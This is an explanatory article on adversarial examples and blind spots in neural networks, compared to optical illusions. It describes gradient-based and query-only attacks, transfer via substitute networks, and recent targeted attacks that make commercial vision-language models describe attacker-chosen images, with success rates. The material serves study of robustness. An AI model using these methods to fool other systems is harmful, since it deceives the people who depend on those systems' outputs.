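# Blind spots of neural networks, their likeness to optical illusions, and how they are found

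## What blind spots and optical illusions are

A neural network is a computer program that learns its behaviour mostly from examples, with few hand-written rules. Neural networks label photographs, play board games and answer questions in ordinary language, often better than people do. They also have blind spots, which are kinds of input on which a trained network fails systematically even though it does well on average. Many of these inputs look easy to a person, so people often compare the failures to optical illusions. The comparison goes back at least to 2017, when OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* described inputs that an attacker designs to cause a mistake as "like optical illusions for machines". It used the phrase as a quick explanation for newcomers and did not argue for it. How well the comparison fits depends on how networks come to make mistakes and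 on what an illusion is.

### How training works

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. An image classifier takes an image as a long list of pixel values and returns a list of scores, one for each category, such as cat or aeroplane. The category with the highest score is its answer. The network computes these scores through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the values from the layer below by its weights, adds up the results and passes on the sum, commonly replacing a negative sum with zero. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) likened the weights to knobs and wrote that a typical system might have hundreds of millions of them. The largest language models now have far more.

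To set a network's weights, a training program runs a small batch of labelled examples through the network and measures the error, which is how far the network's scores are from the correct ones. It then computes a gradient, a list of numbers, one per weight, showing how much the error would rise if that weight rose slightly. The program moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this with new batches until the average error stops falling. Afterwards, engineers measure the network on a test set of examples not used in training. Training lowers the average error but does not limit the error on any single input.

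The same arithmetic also yields a gradient for the input. As LeCun and colleagues explained, backpropagation, the method for computing gradients, works backward from the output through each layer to the input image. It calculates, for each pixel, how much the error would rise if that pixel's value rose slightly. Someone looking for a failure can use this gradient to change the image while keeping the weights fixed, instead of changing the weights as in training.

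A toy network with two pixels shows how small changes to an image can flip the answer. Its score is s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where the x's are pixel values from 0 to 255 and the w's are weights, and a positive score means "cat". With weights 0.5 and −0.4 and pixels 100 and 120, the score is 50 − 48 = 2, so the answer is "cat". The gradient of the score with respect to the weights is (100, 120), the pixel values, and the gradient with respect to the pixels is (0.5, −0.4), the weights. Darkening the first pixel and brightening the second therefore lowers the score. Changing each by 3 gives 0.5 × 97 − 0.4 × 123 = −0.7, so the answer is no longer "cat". In a real network, the gradient with respect to the pixels differs from image to image, so a careful search recomputes it after each small step.

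### Good on average, bad at worst

Suppose a network labels 980 of 1,000 test photographs correctly. Its average-case accuracy, the share of correct answers on ordinary inputs drawn at random, is 98 percent. If the set contains ten photographs of overturned buses and the network mislabels all ten, its accuracy on overturned buses is zero. Fixing this blind spot completely would raise the average-case accuracy by only one percentage point.

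If an attacker can alter each photograph slightly, and some permitted alteration produces a wrong answer for 900 of the 980 photographs the network got right, it still answers only 80 of the 1,000 correctly. Its accuracy falls from 98 percent to 8 percent. The lower figure is its robust accuracy, the share of inputs it still answers correctly after an attacker has changed them within a stated limit. An attacker who can choose the photograph does not need to alter it. Sending one of the original twenty mistakes repeatedly makes the network fail every time, which reduces its accuracy to 0 percent.

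Machine learning researchers usually report only the first of these. Mądry and Kolter pointed out in their tutorial, *Adversarial Robustness*, that the field measures performance by the fraction of mistakes in testing, while the inputs a system meets in use do not follow the distribution it learned from. OpenAI wrote that resisting an attacker requires good outputs for every possible input, and that ordinary use exercises only a tiny part of that range.

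### Adversarial examples and how people find them

An adversarial example is an input chosen by search to make a system fail, usually while a person still sees or judges it correctly. The perturbation is the change that the searcher adds to the original input. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, wrote the usual condition as

d(x′, x) < ε, such that ŷ(x′) ≠ ŷ(x).

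Here x is the original input, x′ the altered one, d a measure of the distance between them, ŷ the network's answer and ε (epsilon) the perturbation limit. Usually d is the largest change in any one pixel, so an ε of 8 lets every pixel change by up to 8 steps on the 0–255 scale, or about 3% of the full range. The toy network above failed within an ε of 4.

This formula compares two of the network's outputs and doesn't include a person's answer. It relies on the distance between the images being small enough that a person would give both the same label. That is a safe assumption for very small ε, and the subject took off in 2013 when researchers found that changes too faint for people to notice could flip a network's answer. For larger or stranger changes, somebody has to check that people would still give both images the same label.

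The search method depends heavily on how much access the searcher has to the system. In the white-box setting, the searcher has the network's weights and can compute the input gradient directly. In OpenAI's example, the searcher takes a picture of an aeroplane, finds the direction in which small pixel changes raise the probability of "cat", and alters the image slightly in that direction, so that the network labels it a cat. In the black-box setting, the searcher can only send inputs and read the outputs. If those outputs include scores, the searcher can use trial and error instead of the gradient, brightening a pixel, sending the image again, and noting whether the score went up or down. Wiyatno and colleagues also listed methods that use a genetic algorithm to breed and select altered images, one of which can succeed by changing a single pixel.

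Withholding a network's confidence scores does not remove its blind spots, as OpenAI illustrated with a thought experiment. If a network reports "99.9% aeroplane, 0.1% cat", an attacker can see which small changes to the image raise the cat score. If it reports only "aeroplane", the attacker sees no effect until the label changes. The network still mislabels every image it would have mislabelled before, but those images are harder to find. The attacker can get around this by training a substitute, a second network that learns to imitate the first from its answers to well-chosen queries. The attacker then computes gradients on the substitute, uses them to build adversarial examples and sends these to the original network, where they very often work too.

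That last step depends on transfer, the tendency of an input that fools one system to also fool another that was not used to find it. Transfer makes systems harder to defend. It is also evidence about the nature of the failures, since a mistake that two separately trained networks share is unlikely to come from a quirk of either one.

Adversarial examples of this sort exploit a network that reacts too strongly to changes that do not matter, but a network can also fail to react to changes that do. A good classifier needs a great deal of invariance, which means that its output stays the same when its input changes in certain ways. LeCun and colleagues used the example of a Samoyed, a white dog that looks much like a wolf. Two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses and places may have hardly a pixel in common, while photographs of a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose against similar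 backgrounds may be nearly identical. The classifier must ignore the large differences between the first two images and respond to the small ones between the second two. It learns which differences to ignore only from its training examples, and it can learn to ignore too many or too few.

### What makes something an illusion

The encyclopedia article *Perceptual illusions* (2020) defines an illusion as a conscious experience that is systematically at odds with reality, is similar across people and stable over time, and persists after people know it is mistaken. An optical illusion is an image that people see in a way that differs systematically from the physical facts.

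The best-known example is a figure that the German sociologist Franz Carl Müller-Lyer published in 1889. It has two lines of equal length, one with short fins at its ends that open outward, away from the line, and the other with fins that fold back over the line, like ordinary arrowheads. The line with the outward fins looks longer. *Is visual perception WEIRD?* (Amir and Firestone, 2025) describes the importance that psychologists and philosophers have attached to the fact that the illusion persists even after people measure the lines. The philosopher Jerry Fodor took it as evidence that vision is partly isolated from a person's beliefs. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman observed that people can learn to recognise the figure, distrust their impression and give the right answer, but one line still looks longer to them.

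The size of the illusion can also be measured. In 1901 the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers had people adjust a device with a sliding part, ten times each, until the two lines looked equal. The remaining difference between their real lengths was the error.

Researchers have long argued about how widely people share the Müller-Lyer illusion. In the 1960s, Marshall Segall and colleagues tested nearly 2,000 people in 16 cultures and found the effect strong among students in Illinois and almost absent among the San of southern Africa. They suggested that people acquire the illusion by growing up among carpentered corners. Amir and Firestone think this is almost certainly false, citing inconsistencies in the cross-cultural data and experiments on animals. In one of these experiments, guppies that had learned to swim to the longer of two lines for food were shown the Müller-Lyer figure, and they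 went to the line with outward fins. Researchers have found similar results in pigeons, horses and bearded dragons. Psychologists still disagree about the influence of culture on vision, but most people see the illusion and err in the same direction, which is enough for a definition. The guppy experiment also tests for an illusion through behaviour alone, in a subject that cannot describe what it sees, and experiments on networks have to work the same way.

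In the checker shadow illusion (Adelson, 1995), a cylinder casts a shadow across a checkerboard. Square A, a dark square in full light, looks much darker than square B, a light square inside the shadow, although the two are the same shade of gray. Live Science's *The Most Amazing Optical Illusions (and How They Work)* reports that both have the value 120-120-120 in an image editor. According to the explanation that the Perceptual Science Group @ MIT publishes with the figure, the visual system tries to determine the shade of the paint on each square, and the amount of light reaching the eye is a poor guide to that. So it compares each square with its neighbours and discounts gradual changes in brightness, which usually come from shadows. B looks light because it is lighter than the squares around it. The group counts this as a success of vision, because people need to know what colour things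 are much more than they need to measure light. Illusions Index's *Adelson's Checker-Shadow Illusion* traces the effect to lightness constancy, the capacity to see a surface as equally light when the illumination changes. This capacity is an invariance in the sense above, and here it makes two identical shades look different.

The eye's blind spot is the place on each retina where the optic nerve passes through, leaving no room for light-sensitive cells. The brain fills the gap from the surroundings, so people rarely notice it. No information arrives from that spot, but when people misjudge the Müller-Lyer lines or a network mislabels an altered photograph, all of the information arrives and the error occurs in processing. The term "blind spot" is borrowed for a network's failures, and it fits mainly because people get so little warning of them in ordinary use.

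### Four claims in one comparison

Wiyatno and colleagues thought the likeness between illusions and adversarial examples more than superficial. One explanation of adversarial examples is that they lie outside the range of natural images, and many illusions likewise exploit perceptual mechanisms that work well until an input is unnatural. Researchers can also use both kinds of error to learn how a system they cannot easily inspect works. But a ruler or a light meter can show that people are wrong about an illusion, whereas most adversarial examples are judged against what people see, so people are right about them almost by definition. Also, a person who has measured the lines in an illusion can know the correct answer and still see the wrong one, but an image classifier has no separate store of beliefs to hold the correct answer while the error persists. The nearest equivalent is to train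 the network on the correct answer and test whether it still fails.

The remark that neural networks have blind spots, like optical illusions, contains or suggests four claims, any of which could be true while others are false.

- Every neural network has such failures. Hardly anyone would deny that every network makes some mistakes. The interesting version is that a determined search will turn up systematic failures on easy inputs in any network, including those that outperform every human at their task. Experiments can examine only one network at a time, so the word "every" needs either a mathematical argument or a long record without exceptions.
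- The failures are characteristic and not random. A random slip should disappear when the input changes a little or when somebody trains the network afresh. A characteristic failure recurs across related inputs, and may transfer to other networks.
- The failures resemble human illusions. This could mean that the inputs that fool networks also fool people, that the figures that fool people also fool networks, or only that both errors come from habits that usually help. Researchers dispute all of these.
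- Greater accuracy removes the failures. The overturned buses show why this does not follow from arithmetic: average-case accuracy can reach 99 percent with a blind spot intact. It might still be true in practice, if whatever makes networks more accurate also happens to cure their odd mistakes. It is also a different matter from adversarial training, in which engineers train a system on inputs that they searched out to make it fail.

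Much of the evidence on these claims depends on how someone found a failure and what happened to it later. A failure that took thousands of steps of search with full access to the weights may never occur in ordinary use, though an attacker could still cause it. One that users stumbled on has already occurred in ordinary use, probably more often than anyone noticed. If a newer system passes the original test, a new search is needed to tell whether the blind spot is gone or the system's training covered only the published examples.

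## Photographs altered too slightly for people to notice

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change that would make a network mislabel an image, and found a barely visible one for every image they tried. Until then, computer vision researchers had mostly assumed that a good image classifier would give the same label to two photographs that nobody can tell apart.

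### The discovery

For an image x with m pixel values between 0 and 1, a network f and a wrong label l, they looked for the change r that would

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ.

Here ‖r‖₂ is the length of the change, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The first condition requires the wrong label, and the second keeps every pixel within the valid range. Solving this exactly is infeasible for a deep network, so they worked on an easier problem, minimising c|r| + loss(x + r, l). The loss is the network's error when l is treated as the correct label, and the constant c controls how heavily changes to the image are penalised. A very high c leaves the image almost unchanged, with its original label, while a very low c changes the label but also much of the image. They searched for a value in between that produced the wrong label with a small change, and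 minimised the expression at each value with a standard optimisation program that follows the input gradient.

Several of the networks were small classifiers for MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. AlexNet, a much larger network, classified photographs from the ImageNet collection. A third kind, with about a billion weights, had learned from ten million unlabelled YouTube images, and the researchers added a car detector on top. AlexNet labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich", although people could not tell them from the originals. Across 64 such images, the typical change to a pixel value was 0.0065, or less than two steps on the 0–255 scale.

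Random changes caused far fewer errors than deliberately chosen ones. When the researchers added so much noise to MNIST digits that people could hardly read them, a network still got 51% right. It got none right when the changes were chosen deliberately, even though those changes were much fainter.

They then showed the altered images to networks that had not been used to make them. Images made to fool a network with two hidden layers of 200 units also fooled one with two layers of 100 units 20.3% of the time, while somewhat stronger random noise never fooled it. For a harder test, they split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained a network on each. Images altered to fool one of these networks raised the other's error rate from about 2% to between 6% and 8%. When the researchers enlarged the changes by more than half, the error rate rose to 43% for one network and 27%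 for the other, while random noise of the same size left both below 3%.

Because of these shared failures, Szegedy and colleagues wrote of "intrinsic blind spots" that neither chance in one training run nor the particular images in one training set could fully explain. The failures still depended partly on the individual network, since most of the smallest changes did not fool a network trained on the other half of the training images.

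The researchers guessed that adversarial examples might sit in tiny pockets among ordinary images, as the rational numbers lie among the real numbers. The pockets would be so rare that a test photograph almost never fell into one, but so densely spread that every photograph had one close by. The researchers also calculated upper bounds on how much each of AlexNet's eight layers could stretch a change passing through it. The bounds ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product is roughly 790,000. A product this large allows for adversarial examples but doesn't prove that any exist, whereas a small one would have ruled them out.

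### One step along the gradient

The 2013 search needed a long optimisation for every image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, which they called the fast gradient sign method:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

J is the network's error on image x with correct label y, θ is the weights, and ∇ₓ J is the gradient of the error with respect to the pixels. The method uses only the signs of the numbers in this gradient. It adds ε to each pixel value where the gradient is positive and subtracts ε where it is negative. Since the limit applies to each pixel separately, changing each one by the full ε raises the error most, at least as long as the gradient stays roughly the same over so short a step.

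Their demonstration used GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier, and a photograph of a panda, which GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They set ε to 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest difference that an ordinary 8-bit image can store. The perturbation looks like coloured static when magnified but is invisible once added to the photograph. GoogLeNet labelled the altered photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

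The method also worked on whole test sets. With ε set to 0.25 of the brightness range, a deep network misread 89.4% of altered MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change of that size would be obvious in a photograph, but the digits are almost pure black and white, so people can still read them easily. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, an ε of 0.1 (after the images were preprocessed) produced an error rate of 87%.

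### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with a sum. Take a single unit, whose output is a weighted sum of its n inputs. After a perturbation η this output is

w · (x + η) = w · x + w · η.

If each entry of η is +ε where the weight is positive and −ε where it is negative, every term of w · η is positive. The output then rises by εmn, where m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of pixels. This increase is proportional to the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

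If the signs are random, about half of the terms are negative and most of the sum cancels, typically leaving about εm√n. Well-chosen signs are therefore about √n times as effective as random ones. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, so n is 150,528 and √n is about 388. With weights of average size 0.001 and a change of one step on the 0–255 scale, the chosen signs raise the output by about 150, while random signs typically move it by about 0.4. Random noise would need steps of about 388 to have the same effect, more than the whole range of a pixel.

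For the two-pixel toy network described earlier, the advantage is only √2, or about 1.4. People's intuitions about small changes come from situations with few dimensions, which may be one reason the effect surprised so many researchers.

### Longer searches, and searches from outside

A real network's gradient changes as the image changes, so a single long step can miss. The usual remedy is to take many short steps and compute the gradient afresh each time:

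xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₜ, y)) ).

The step size α is smaller than ε, and Π moves any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to the limit. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Kurakin and colleagues introduced an iterated version in 2016, along with a targeted one that moves the image toward a chosen label. Researchers now mostly call the procedure projected gradient descent. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues took 50 steps of ε/4 and ran the search five times per image. Four steps in the same direction reach the limit, and the remaining ones correct the direction.

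Testing one pixel value at a time is slow for someone without access to a network's weights. A single estimate of the gradient for a 224 by 224 colour image would take more than 150,000 queries, so practical methods change many pixels at once. The widely used Square Attack alters square patches at random and keeps the changes that help fool the network. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) compared it with a new method on ImageNet classifiers, with an ε of 0.05, and found that Square Attack often succeeded within very few queries. The paper attributes this to Square Attack's carefully tuned starting pattern, which the attack's designers had built for an older type of network.

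Attacks that can only query a network seem to need larger changes to the image than attacks that use its gradient. *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tested a range of general-purpose optimisers against a CIFAR-10 classifier. Almost none succeeded when the perturbation limit, ε, was 0.01, but most changed the majority of labels at 0.1. Stevinson and colleagues used the gradient and found successful perturbations on the same kind of image at 2/255, or about 0.008.

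Transfer needs no queries if the attacker uses networks that anyone can download as substitutes. *Beyond Random Starts* (2026) describes current practice as a search that runs for hundreds of steps against several vision encoders at once. A vision encoder is the part of a vision-language model that turns an image into numbers for the language part. The attacker uses the search to make these numbers resemble those of another picture, hoping that an encoder not used in the search will also confuse the two pictures.

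### Current vision-language models

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in ordinary sentences, still show the effect despite having learned from far more data than AlexNet or GoogLeNet. Banerjee and Saifuddin (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Relational Reasoning in LVLMs*, tested Gemma-4, an open model from Google, with ten steps of gradient search and an ε of 4 on the 0–255 scale. The search pushed the encoder's description of the altered image as far as possible from its description of the original, without using the questions or answers. Accuracy fell from 56% to 42% on questions about everyday scenes, and from 76% to 17% on multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. Random noise within the same limit changed accuracy on the everyday scenes by less than a quarter of a percentage point, roughly as one would expect from the √n argument.

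In the everyday scenes, scores fell most on questions about how objects relate to each other. Gemma-4 lost 16 points on questions such as whether a biscuit lies to the left of a banana, and 8 on questions about single objects. On the X-rays, however, it lost slightly more on questions about whether something was present than on questions about where it was.

Companies keep the weights of their commercial models secret, so attacks on these models rely on transfer. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) altered 100 photographs to try to make three commercial models, since succeeded by newer ones, describe a different picture that the attacker had chosen. Another language model judged whether the descriptions matched, and it agreed with people in 94% of the 300 cases checked. The success rates below come from a version of the attack that also sent each model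 121 queries per image to learn which parts of the photograph most affected its answers.

| Perturbation limit (0–255 scale) | GPT-5 | Gemini-3.5-Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 26% | 11% | 1% |
| 8 | 82% | 46% | 5% |
| 16 | 97% | 85% | 70% |

With no queries to the commercial model, the rates at a limit of 16 were 93%, 81% and 64%. Longer reasoning before the answer did not help much. Claude Sonnet 4.6 in extended thinking mode still gave the attacker's description for 60% of the images.

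The attacks succeed most often with changes that people might notice. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) found that perturbations with a limit of 8 were perceptually about as large as cropping two pixels from the edge of an image and resizing it. A minority were visible on close inspection, and a limit of 16 allows changes twice as large. The targeted attack mostly failed at a limit of 4, where changes are hardest to see. But getting a model to describe one particular wrong picture is much harder than getting any wrong answer from it, as the fall in Gemma-4's accuracy at the same limit suggests. The low figures for Claude Sonnet 4.6 also depend on the attack. At a limit of 16, two earlier methods succeeded against it only 9% and 20% of the time, while the new one reached 70%, so a failed attack is weak evidence that a model is safe.

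### Is the cause too much linearity?

Goodfellow and colleagues thought that the sum εmn mostly explained why such small changes fool networks. Engineers build networks largely out of linear parts because that makes them easy to train, and a nearly linear function of 150,528 inputs can change a great deal when every input changes a little.

This explanation makes several testable predictions. Plain linear classifiers should also fail, and they do. A one-layer classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error of 1.6% got 99% wrong after the one-step perturbation. Adversarial examples should also fill broad regions. Moving an image steadily along the gradient direction produced a wrong label that lasted over a wide range, which contradicts the idea that adversarial examples occupy tiny pockets. Finally, networks that have learned roughly the same linear function should make the same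 mistakes. When a deep network and a one-layer classifier both mislabelled an altered digit, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. The deep network's agreement was only 54.3% with a strongly nonlinear network, whose units respond only to inputs close to a stored pattern. The nonlinear network was still wrong on 55% of altered digits, but its average confidence in those errors was 1.2%. It also classified ordinary digits much less well than the deep networks.

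Measurements of how linear networks are have cast doubt on the linear explanation. Networks of the common type are piecewise linear, meaning that they compute one linear function within a small region of inputs and another in the next. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counted the regions between an image and its adversarial version. If the linear explanation were literally true, both should lie in the same region. They did not, and the path toward the adversarial version crossed more boundaries than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption. That may be too strong, because a line with many slight bends can still be nearly straight, and the count does not measure how sharp the bends are. The success of the one-step method is another reason to doubt the paper's conclusion.

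The arithmetic is also incomplete, because a larger image gives the attacker more pixels to alter but also gives the network more real evidence of a panda. If both grow in proportion to n, the attacker gains nothing from size. The important question is why networks give so much weight to patterns that look like static to people.

### Features that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) answered in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that those patterns are informative. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, such as how furry it looks. For two categories with labels y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero, meaning that it tends to point to the correct label. It is robust if the average stays above zero even when an attacker makes the most damaging permitted change to each image.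 Some useful features are not robust. Training rewards a network for using anything that predicts the label, so a faint texture that separates cats from dogs can be as useful to it as the shape of their ears.

To test this, they built a training set in which nearly every label looked wrong to a person. For example, they took a photograph of a dog from CIFAR-10 and chose "cat" as its new label. They used the gradients of an ordinary trained network to alter the photograph slightly until that network labelled it "cat", then filed it under "cat", although it still looked like a dog. After doing the same to the whole training set, they trained a new network on it and tested that network on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

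When the new category was chosen at random for each photograph, the network got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% expected from guessing. A second version used a fixed rule, so that all the dogs, for example, were given the same wrong category, and the network got 43.7% right.

The lower figure, from the fixed rule, is the stronger evidence. When the new labels are random, the dog's visible shape is no help in predicting the label, but the perturbation may add faint traces of visible features. The researcher Gabriel Goh found that these traces could account for a small part of the accuracy. Under the fixed rule, the visible shape is consistently paired with the wrong label, so a network that learned from it would label real dogs as cats. Since the network did much better than chance on real photographs, the perturbations must have contained evidence about the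 categories in a form that people do not notice.

If this is right, networks that learn more of the same fragile features should share more adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on a relabelled set of images made with a sixth network. The better a design learned from this set, the more often the sixth network's adversarial examples fooled normally trained networks of that design.

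The experiment shows that such features exist, but not that every adversarial example exploits them. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer to other networks and from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to the particular weights of one network. They may help explain why so many of the smallest perturbations in the 2013 experiments fooled only the network they were made for.

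The features may also be less alien than they first seemed. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them respond to small pieces of things people use to recognise objects, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that the features are as useful as ordinary ones. If they were, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone, and good scores on the original labelling task do not show that it can.

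### Too many features in too few dimensions

Neither explanation goes into how a network stores its features, and a third one starts there. A layer with d units has room for only d directions at right angles to each other. Networks seem to keep track of many more features than that by giving them directions that overlap slightly, an arrangement that researchers call superposition. When the network reads off feature j, it gets

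aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all other features i,

where aᵢ is how active feature i is and vᵢ is its direction. The first term is the feature itself, and the rest is interference. An ordinary image activates few features at once, so the interference stays small. An attacker can activate many of them slightly. If 200 features each overlap with the "cat" direction by 0.05, and the attacker raises each by 0.1, the interference adds up to 200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1, which could equal the signal from a real cat. The arithmetic is the same as in the linear account, but it applies to features inside the network instead of pixels.

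Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on toy networks that had to fit 100 features into 20 units. Networks that packed in more features were generally more vulnerable, and training the networks on adversarial examples reduced the packing. Nobody can yet vary the packing directly in ResNet18, a real ImageNet classifier, so Gorton and Lewis counted its active features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break a layer's activity down into separate features. In ResNet18's last stage, ordinary images activated about 126 features on average, and images altered by iterated search activated about 351. The count was only 128 for images altered by the one-step method, so it is doubtful that every perturbation works this way.

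Stevinson and colleagues made more precise predictions using small networks whose features they knew exactly. They calculated from the arrangement of the features which perturbation should work best, and gradient search found perturbations that pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 would be identical). When the network had as many dimensions as categories, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. The arrangement of the features also affected how often adversarial examples transferred between networks: 5% did when the training data let the features settle into any arrangement, compared with 98% when correlations in the data forced them into the same one every time. This may explain why networks trained on different photographs of the same world would share blind spots.

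Superposition predicts attacks less well in real image classifiers. When Stevinson and colleagues reduced the last layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier to two dimensions, the overlaps between categories predicted the pattern of the attacks with a correlation of 0.89, but the classifier was only 59% accurate on ordinary images. With ten dimensions for the ten categories, accuracy was 89% and the correlation fell to 0.16, yet gradient search still fooled the network. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but is not the only cause.

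The three explanations are compatible and differ mainly in the cures they imply. The linear explanation implies that engineers need networks that are less linear but still trainable. The feature explanation implies that they have to stop networks from using some of the evidence in the data, which may reduce accuracy. If superposition is the main cause, as Gorton and Lewis think possible, a robust network must represent fewer features for its size. All three explanations allow that some network could be free of the problem, but other researchers have tried to prove that, in simple cases, every network that makes any errors must have it.

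## Two nested spheres and the argument that every imperfect network has nearby errors

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, better known as *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) proved a result of this kind for an artificial task. The task uses two spheres with the same centre in 500-dimensional space, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. Each input is a list of 500 numbers giving a random point on one of the spheres, and the network has to decide which sphere the point is on. A one-line program can do this perfectly by calculating the point's distance from the centre.

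The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million points. The network then classified 20 million new random points without error. Next they searched for errors, starting from random points and following the input gradient for up to 1,000 small steps. After each step they moved the point back onto its sphere, so the correct answer never changed and nobody had to judge what the altered input looked like. On the inner sphere, the search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

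These errors lie exactly where the ordinary inputs lie, so adversarial examples on this task are not unnatural inputs. The errors seem to depend on the number of dimensions. The same search found none when the spheres had fewer than 100 dimensions, though it could have missed some.

A simpler network showed how a system can be almost perfect on average and still badly wrong. Its score reduces to

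α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² − 1,

where the z's are the input's coordinates after a rotation, the α's are learned, and a positive score means "outer sphere". The network is perfect only if every α lies between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. But on a random point of the inner sphere each z² is around 1/500, so the sum comes close to the average of the α's, and the network is nearly always right if that average is in range. After training on a million points, well over half of the α's were out of range, yet the network made no errors on 20 million random points. The researchers estimated its error rate at 10⁻¹¹ or lower. An attacker needs only one α above 1, and can move a point on the inner sphere along that axis until the score turns positive.

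With an unlimited supply of fresh training points, the same design got every α right and had no adversarial examples. When a network started with perfect values and was trained further, it developed adversarial examples within 1,000 steps, because training improved the average score but made the worst case worse.

### Why a small set of errors is close to almost everything

Suppose a network mislabels a share μ of the inner sphere. According to the theorem, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

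Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve (2.33 for 99%). In 500 dimensions this comes to 0.10 for an error rate of 1%, and to 0.23 for one in ten million. Nothing about the network's design or training enters the formula.

The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality, a result about how compact a set of a given size can be. Of all error sets with the same area, the one furthest from the other points on average is a cap, the piece that a flat cut slices off the sphere. On an ordinary globe of radius 1, a cap with 1% of the surface begins at a height of 0.98 above the equator, near the pole. In 500 dimensions, the squares of 500 coordinates have to add up to 1, so any one coordinate is typically about 1/√500, or 0.045. Nearly all of the surface therefore lies close to the equator, and a cap with 1%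 of it begins at a height of only 0.10. Most points are then close to the cap, and on average they are even closer to an error set of any other shape with the same area.

Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with 29 million weights. Whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the nearest errors were about as far away as the theorem allows. So on this task, if a network makes any errors, their closeness needs no explanation beyond the theorem.

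### Photographs with random noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, applied similar reasoning to photographs. Suppose a network labels a photograph correctly but mislabels 1% of noisy copies, made by adding a random amount with standard deviation σ to each of the photograph's n pixel values. Suppose also that the network's errors fill a half-space, meaning everything on the far side of a flat boundary. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can cause an error, and this part follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Since 1% of a bell curve lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, the boundary must be 2.33σ from the photograph.

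The noise also has components in all the other directions, which make it much longer without making errors more likely. Its typical length is σ√n, or about 388σ for a 224 by 224 colour image, so the nearest error, at a distance of 2.33σ, is about 167 times closer to the photograph than a typical noisy copy is. If σ is 25 steps on the 0–255 scale, a perturbation of length 2.33σ changes the pixel values by only about 0.15 steps on average.

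| Share of noisy copies mislabelled | Distance to the nearest error | How many times longer the typical noise is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33σ | 167 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.09σ | 126 |
| 1 in a million | 4.75σ | 82 |
| 1 in a billion | 6.00σ | 65 |

Cutting the network's error rate in noise from one in a hundred to one in a million only about doubles the distance to the nearest error. Networks could therefore become more accurate for a very long time and still have nearby errors. Even modest reliability in noise is hard to reach. When Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with noise of σ = 0.15 (on a scale from 0 to 1), it got 99.9% of the noisy training images right but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

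Real networks do not have flat boundaries, so the researchers checked the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. They measured how much noise caused a 1% error rate on each image and then searched for the nearest error. Most results were close to the prediction, but the formula can be far off for a single image. One network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". By the formula, the nearest poodle error should be at a distance of 0.246, and the researchers found one at 0.189. When they searched for any wrong label, however, they found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024.

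The conclusion that the photograph itself lies near an error depends on the half-space assumption. A classifier that is right about everything within 389.6σ of the photograph and wrong about everything beyond would also mislabel about 1% of the noisy copies, but the photograph would be 389.6σ from the nearest error. For an error set of any shape, the mathematics guarantees only that at least half of the noisy copies lie within 2.33σ of an error. Ford and colleagues found a real exception to the half-space picture in an adversarially trained MNIST network, which resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary network but did no better in noise.

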